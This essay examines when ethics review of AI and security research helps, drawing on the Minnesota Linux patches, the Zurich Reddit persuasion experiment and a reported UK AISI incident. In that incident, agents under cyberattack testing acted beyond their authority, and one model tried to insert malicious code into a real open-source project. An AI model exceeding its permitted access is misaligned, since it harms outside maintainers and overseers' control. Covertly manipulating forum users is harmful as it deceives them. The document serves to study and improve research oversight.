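The policy allows a laboratory to train a model that predicts how mutations affect a plant virus. If a partner then applies for a grant to make a variant that the model predicts will infect a second crop, the policy applies to the partner's proposal. If the partner's laboratory is in a listed country, federal agencies may not fund the joint work, even if it is entirely computational.

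Computational biologists may still have to complete paperwork. The policy counts bioinformatics as life sciences research, and universities with federal life sciences funding must check all their life sciences research, including privately funded projects, against the policy's definitions. Applicants for federal grants must state in writing whether their work falls under the policy, and the national body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Universities also need a review panel of at least five experts by mid-January 2027. The policy is inconsistent about which universities need a panel, since one passage includes all that receive federal life sciences money and another includes only those with potentially dangerous research.

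If review waits until someone wants to build a design, the laboratory may already have published the model, and the person who builds the design may work in another country and have no federal grant. Waiting makes some sense, because a sequence can't infect anyone while it exists only on a computer, but it leaves a gap that the DNA screening policy of November 2026 doesn't close. The Congressional Research Service points out that the policy's duties fall on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of design tools.

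### Flawed patches for Linux

AI and computer security research can also directly harm people whom no one regards as participants. In 2020 two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, studied whether someone could slip faults into open-source software. Using false identities, they sent deliberately flawed changes to the maintainers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. The maintainers did not know they were part of an experiment.

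The paper went to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, which later published a frank account of what went wrong (IEEE S&P, 2021). Four reviewers liked the paper, and their scores put it in the top 5 per cent of submissions. One reviewer briefly mentioned a possible ethical problem, but nobody followed it up.

People outside the conference objected in November 2020, when the authors posted their summary on Twitter. The organisers asked the authors to consult their university's ethics board only after these objections, when the experiment was over and the conference had accepted the paper. The board decided that the study was not research on human subjects and was therefore outside its remit. This reassured the organisers, and they kept the paper.

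In April 2021 another project by the same group revived the dispute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, a senior Linux developer banned the whole university from contributing. The conference's reviewers now examined the case properly and found that the authors had given the ethics board too little detail about the experiment. They also found that a simulated software project would have produced results at least as good with much less risk. The authors withdrew the paper before the organisers could vote on retracting it.

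None of the three faulty patches got into Linux, but Linux developers then had to recheck all the researchers' known earlier contributions, as LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* describes. The University of Minnesota's computer science department apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). The conference set up an ethics committee, and approval from a university board no longer exempts a paper from ethics review.

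### A secret experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich consulted their ethics committee before testing whether AI could change people's minds in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over four months, their AI accounts wrote 1,783 comments without users' knowledge, according to The Decoder. For some comments, the model tailored its arguments to the user's likely age, gender or politics, which another model had guessed from the user's earlier posts.

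A university spokeswoman told the *Washington Post* that the committee had reviewed a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation (Ho, 2025). One of the project's four studies involved chatbots in online forums, so the committee knew at least the outline. It warned the researchers that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

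The researchers knowingly broke the forum's rules. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that they also falsely told the AI model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent. It adds that the committee later issued a formal warning to the project's leader but judged the risks to be minimal. The university stood by its approval, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the committee promised stricter reviews and said it would contact online communities before future studies.

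Minnesota's board reviewed the experiment only after it had taken place, and had too little information to judge it. Zurich's board reviewed its study in time to prevent the harm and saw that the study was difficult, but could not enforce its own recommendations. A university that only moved review earlier would still have a board without that power.

### An AI agent leaves its test

Researchers who use AI agents may contact strangers without meaning to. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. The models had internet access, and the institute had switched off some of their safety filters. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

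The institute then reviewed 122 test runs with seven models and found 19 cases of unsanctioned behaviour, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026). In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute changed its testing procedures afterwards. It also pointed out that agents can cause harm by exceeding their authority, even when nobody intends misuse, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (MLex, 2026).

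The Minnesota researchers had done a similar thing to Linux, but deliberately. Nobody intended it here, so a form covering only the researchers' plans would have missed the danger. An ethics board would probably have seen no human subjects in the test. The institute at least had a security team watching its network, which few university laboratories can afford for a student's experiment.

### Review as a condition of a grant

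Stanford's Ethics and Society Review examines AI projects that the university's ethics board doesn't cover. Since 2020 it has worked with the university's institute for AI research, which awards grants. Applicants write about a page on the harm their project could do to society and what they will do about it. The institute picks the proposals it wants to fund, and at least two academics from different fields read each one. These reviewers can ask for changes or a meeting. The institute makes the final decision, but it releases the money only once the review is complete.

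In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a further response on all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41 proposals. On 26 of the small projects, the reviewers raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned.

Bernstein and colleagues, who set up the review, also surveyed the people who went through it, and about 58 per cent said it had influenced their project's design. Because so few people answered, the true share could be anywhere from 37 to 77 per cent, according to Stanford CASBS's *Ethics and Society Review*. Of 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a specific change they had made. One team had rebuilt its main research question around privacy. Another researcher might have made changes but had already collected the data.

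All the respondents were willing to take part again, but this is weak evidence in the review's favor because they had all received their grants. The panel never refused anyone, which may mean that it coached every team to a good solution or that it settled for too little. One team wanted to measure workers' stress with sensors, and the panel asked how the team would keep employers from misusing them. The team replied mainly with plans for protecting its own data, then promised to explain the design's privacy features in its papers. The panel accepted this, although explaining those features in a paper will not prevent an employer from misusing the sensors.

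By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Deliberate misuse came up in 61 per cent of the projects, second only to bias at 80 per cent. In one project, researchers planned a model to predict whether new chemicals were toxic. While filling in the form, they realised that someone could use the model to find poisons. They asked officials, companies and other scientists for advice, found the existing guidance inadequate, and went back to the panel, which then began work on guidance for AI misuse in biomedicine.

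The European Union has used a similar review process on a much larger scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes a research programme in which every applicant filled in an ethics checklist. At least two outside experts then screened many of the proposals in line for funding.

Grant review misses projects that need no grant, and some AI experiments cost only a few dollars. It also happens before the details of an experiment are settled. Stanford's panel looks at each project again in its annual grant report, but an experiment as short as the Reddit one, which lasted four months, could end before then.

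### What conferences can do

AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, so conferences can set conditions for almost everyone in the field. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest, began requiring every paper to include a statement on its broader impact, but it gave authors little guidance. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) found that some authors were specific about consequences such as bias or lost privacy, while others were vague. It also cites research in which authors were unsure how the statements would be assessed and wished they had seen examples.

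A year later NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist, published ethics guidelines and gave its ethics reviewers more influence. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers could not reject a paper on ethical grounds alone in 2020, but could from 2021. The organisers still wanted the process to be "educational, not prohibitive".

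Ethics reviewers see only papers that an ordinary reviewer has flagged. The *OpenReview NeurIPS 2021 Summary Report* lists 452 ethics reviews and 37,284 ordinary ones, a ratio of about one to 82. In 2022, ethics reviewers confirmed problems in 31 papers. NeurIPS (2022) rated 25 of these cases as serious and four as severe enough to recommend rejection or acceptance only after further review.

The main conferences still have different rules in 2026:

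- NeurIPS keeps its checklist and its ethics reviewers. NeurIPS (2026) does not publicly label flagged papers, and authors of accepted papers choose whether to publish their ethics review.
- ICLR, another large AI conference, has a box on its review form for flagging ethical concerns. It publishes all submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers.
- Conferences on language processing that use a shared review system do not require an ethics section. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* complain that reviewers wrongly flag many papers just because the section is missing.
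- Security conferences differ most. In a comparison of six by Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, USENIX Security requires an ethics section that covers who might be affected, benefits and harms, and precautions. Others require only some of this or merely encourage it. None of the six requires every paper to discuss misuse.

ICLR's openness made it possible to test whether flags change anything. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found 107 flagged papers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. They then looked for flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn from ICLR and later appeared elsewhere, and compared the two versions of 446 papers.

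| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then abandoned those concessions after their papers were rejected. Usually only one reviewer had raised the concern, and reviewers at the next conference might never hear of it. One researcher told Nishi and colleagues that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers".

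The study may underestimate the effect of flags because it cannot count projects that authors gave up. It also covers only papers that ICLR did not publish, and organisers have more influence over papers they want to accept. At a language-processing conference in 2021, reviewers and organisers flagged about 150 papers. NAACL (2021) reports that seven of these were accepted on specific conditions. The organisers eventually gave six of them final acceptance and rejected the seventh. This is a small number, but these authors had to satisfy the conditions before they could publish.

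### When a review can still help

The best time for a review depends on the kind of harm.

| Time of review | What can still change | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | The research question, the partners and the choice of data | About a page from each applicant and at least two readers per proposal | Projects without a grant, and later changes of plan |
| Just before the experiment | Whether people give consent, whether the test uses a real system or a copy, and what an AI agent can reach | A delay of days or weeks for risky projects | Harm from the results, which nobody knows yet |
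| Publication | The claims, and whether to release the code, data or model | Time from thousands of reviewers, and sometimes a rejected paper | Harm that the experiment has already done |

A check just before the experiment could have prevented the harm in both the Linux and the Reddit cases. A conference can punish the authors and discourage others, but it sees such a study only after the maintainers have wasted their time. Nishi and colleagues want conferences to require a short, early ethics submission before the full paper. This would help, but a student often does not know in March which conference the paper will go to in September.

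For a new dataset or model, a review at publication is more useful, because much of the risk comes from releasing it. It is also the only one of the three reviews that can consider what the researchers found.

### Does more review do more harm than good?

Many researchers dislike the idea of another committee. They argue that review delays harmless work and teaches people to fill in forms, and that universities want it mainly to protect themselves.

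When USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory in 2025, it rejected over 20 per cent of papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. Several of the 20 security researchers whom Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed for *Reflection, Education, Consistency* warned that too many rules would lead people to have an AI model write the section. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) say in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that some researchers in medicine and other fields with long experience of ethics boards already treat approval as a box to tick.

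The Zurich case fits the charge that institutions use review to protect themselves. The university stood by its approval and warned the researcher, so its record showed no fault of its own. Even at Stanford, 73 per cent of respondents said the review had made public criticism of their project less likely.

However, avoiding criticism and avoiding harm often require the same changes. People criticised the Linux study because it deceived maintainers and put their software at risk, and a test on simulated software would have avoided both. Because there was no early review, the Linux developers had to search through old contributions, and a ban applied to everyone at the university, including people who had never heard of the project.

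The delay caused by review is a good reason not to review everything equally. Stanford's panel passed 25 of its 35 small projects without asking for a reply, so most applicants only had to write a page and read some comments. The USENIX rule applied to every paper, even harmless ones.

Dawson and colleagues propose reviewing a study after it finishes as well as before it starts, so that reviewers can learn whether the risks they worried about were the ones that mattered. At least one reviewer should come from outside the university and speak for the people affected, to make it harder for the university to protect itself. For example, a forum moderator could have told the Zurich committee that users would be furious.

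### A minimum procedure for a laboratory of ten

A small laboratory doesn't have to wait for its university. Suppose a professor, two postdoctoral researchers and seven students start 12 projects a year. Before each one, the person leading it answers five questions on a single page:

1. Which people or computer systems outside the laboratory will the project affect, and have they or their owners agreed?
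2. What can our AI agents reach, and who is watching them?
3. Does anyone plan to make a biological design that comes out of this work, and does any partner count as an entity of concern?
4. What is the worst use that someone could make of the results, and would our code, data or model make it easier?
5. What have an ethics board, a funder or earlier reviewers already said about this work?

A lab member who works on a different project reads the page. The project needs outside review if it affects people who have not agreed, gives an agent access to the open internet, may lead to a dangerous biological design, or could produce a tool for serious harm.

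| When | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project starts | The project's leader fills in the page | 1 hour |
| Within two days | Another member reads it | 20 minutes |
| Before a risky experiment | Two outsiders read the full plan, and either can stop it | 1 hour each |
| When the plan changes, and before publication | The leader updates the page and the other member rereads it | 15 minutes each time |

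If three of the 12 projects need outsiders and each page needs two updates, the work for a year comes to:

12 × 60 + 12 × 20 + 3 × 120 + 24 × 15 = 1,680 minutes, or 28 hours

This is less than three hours per member. One outsider should know the technology, and the other should belong to the group that the project could harm. Even experienced reviewers often disagree, so the reviewers should write down their views before they talk to each other.

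The professor must not be able to overrule the outside reviewers, because the risky project may be the professor's own favourite. Students depend on the professor for references and may hesitate to object, so they should have the reviewers' contact details and be free to write to them without asking permission.

If a study might involve people, the laboratory should also send its full plan, including anything participants will not be told, to the university's ethics board before it contacts anyone. If the board replies that the study is not research on human subjects, the board does not have to review it, but the two outsiders still have to decide whether it should go ahead.

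For example, a student may want to test whether an AI agent can fix bugs in open-source software by letting it send its fixes to real projects. Her answers to the first two questions trigger an outside review, and one of the reviewers maintains such software. He suggests running the agent on a copy of the code, on a computer without internet access. She can then check the best fixes herself and offer them under her own name to maintainers who have agreed to look at them. This takes her a week to set up.

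Two months later the agent needs technical manuals from the web. She updates the page, and her colleague suggests downloading the manuals instead of connecting the agent to the internet. In autumn a conference rejects her paper, and one reviewer flags it because she has not explained how the maintainers consented. She adds the flag to her page under the fifth question, so that she and her colleague must address it before submitting the paper elsewhere.
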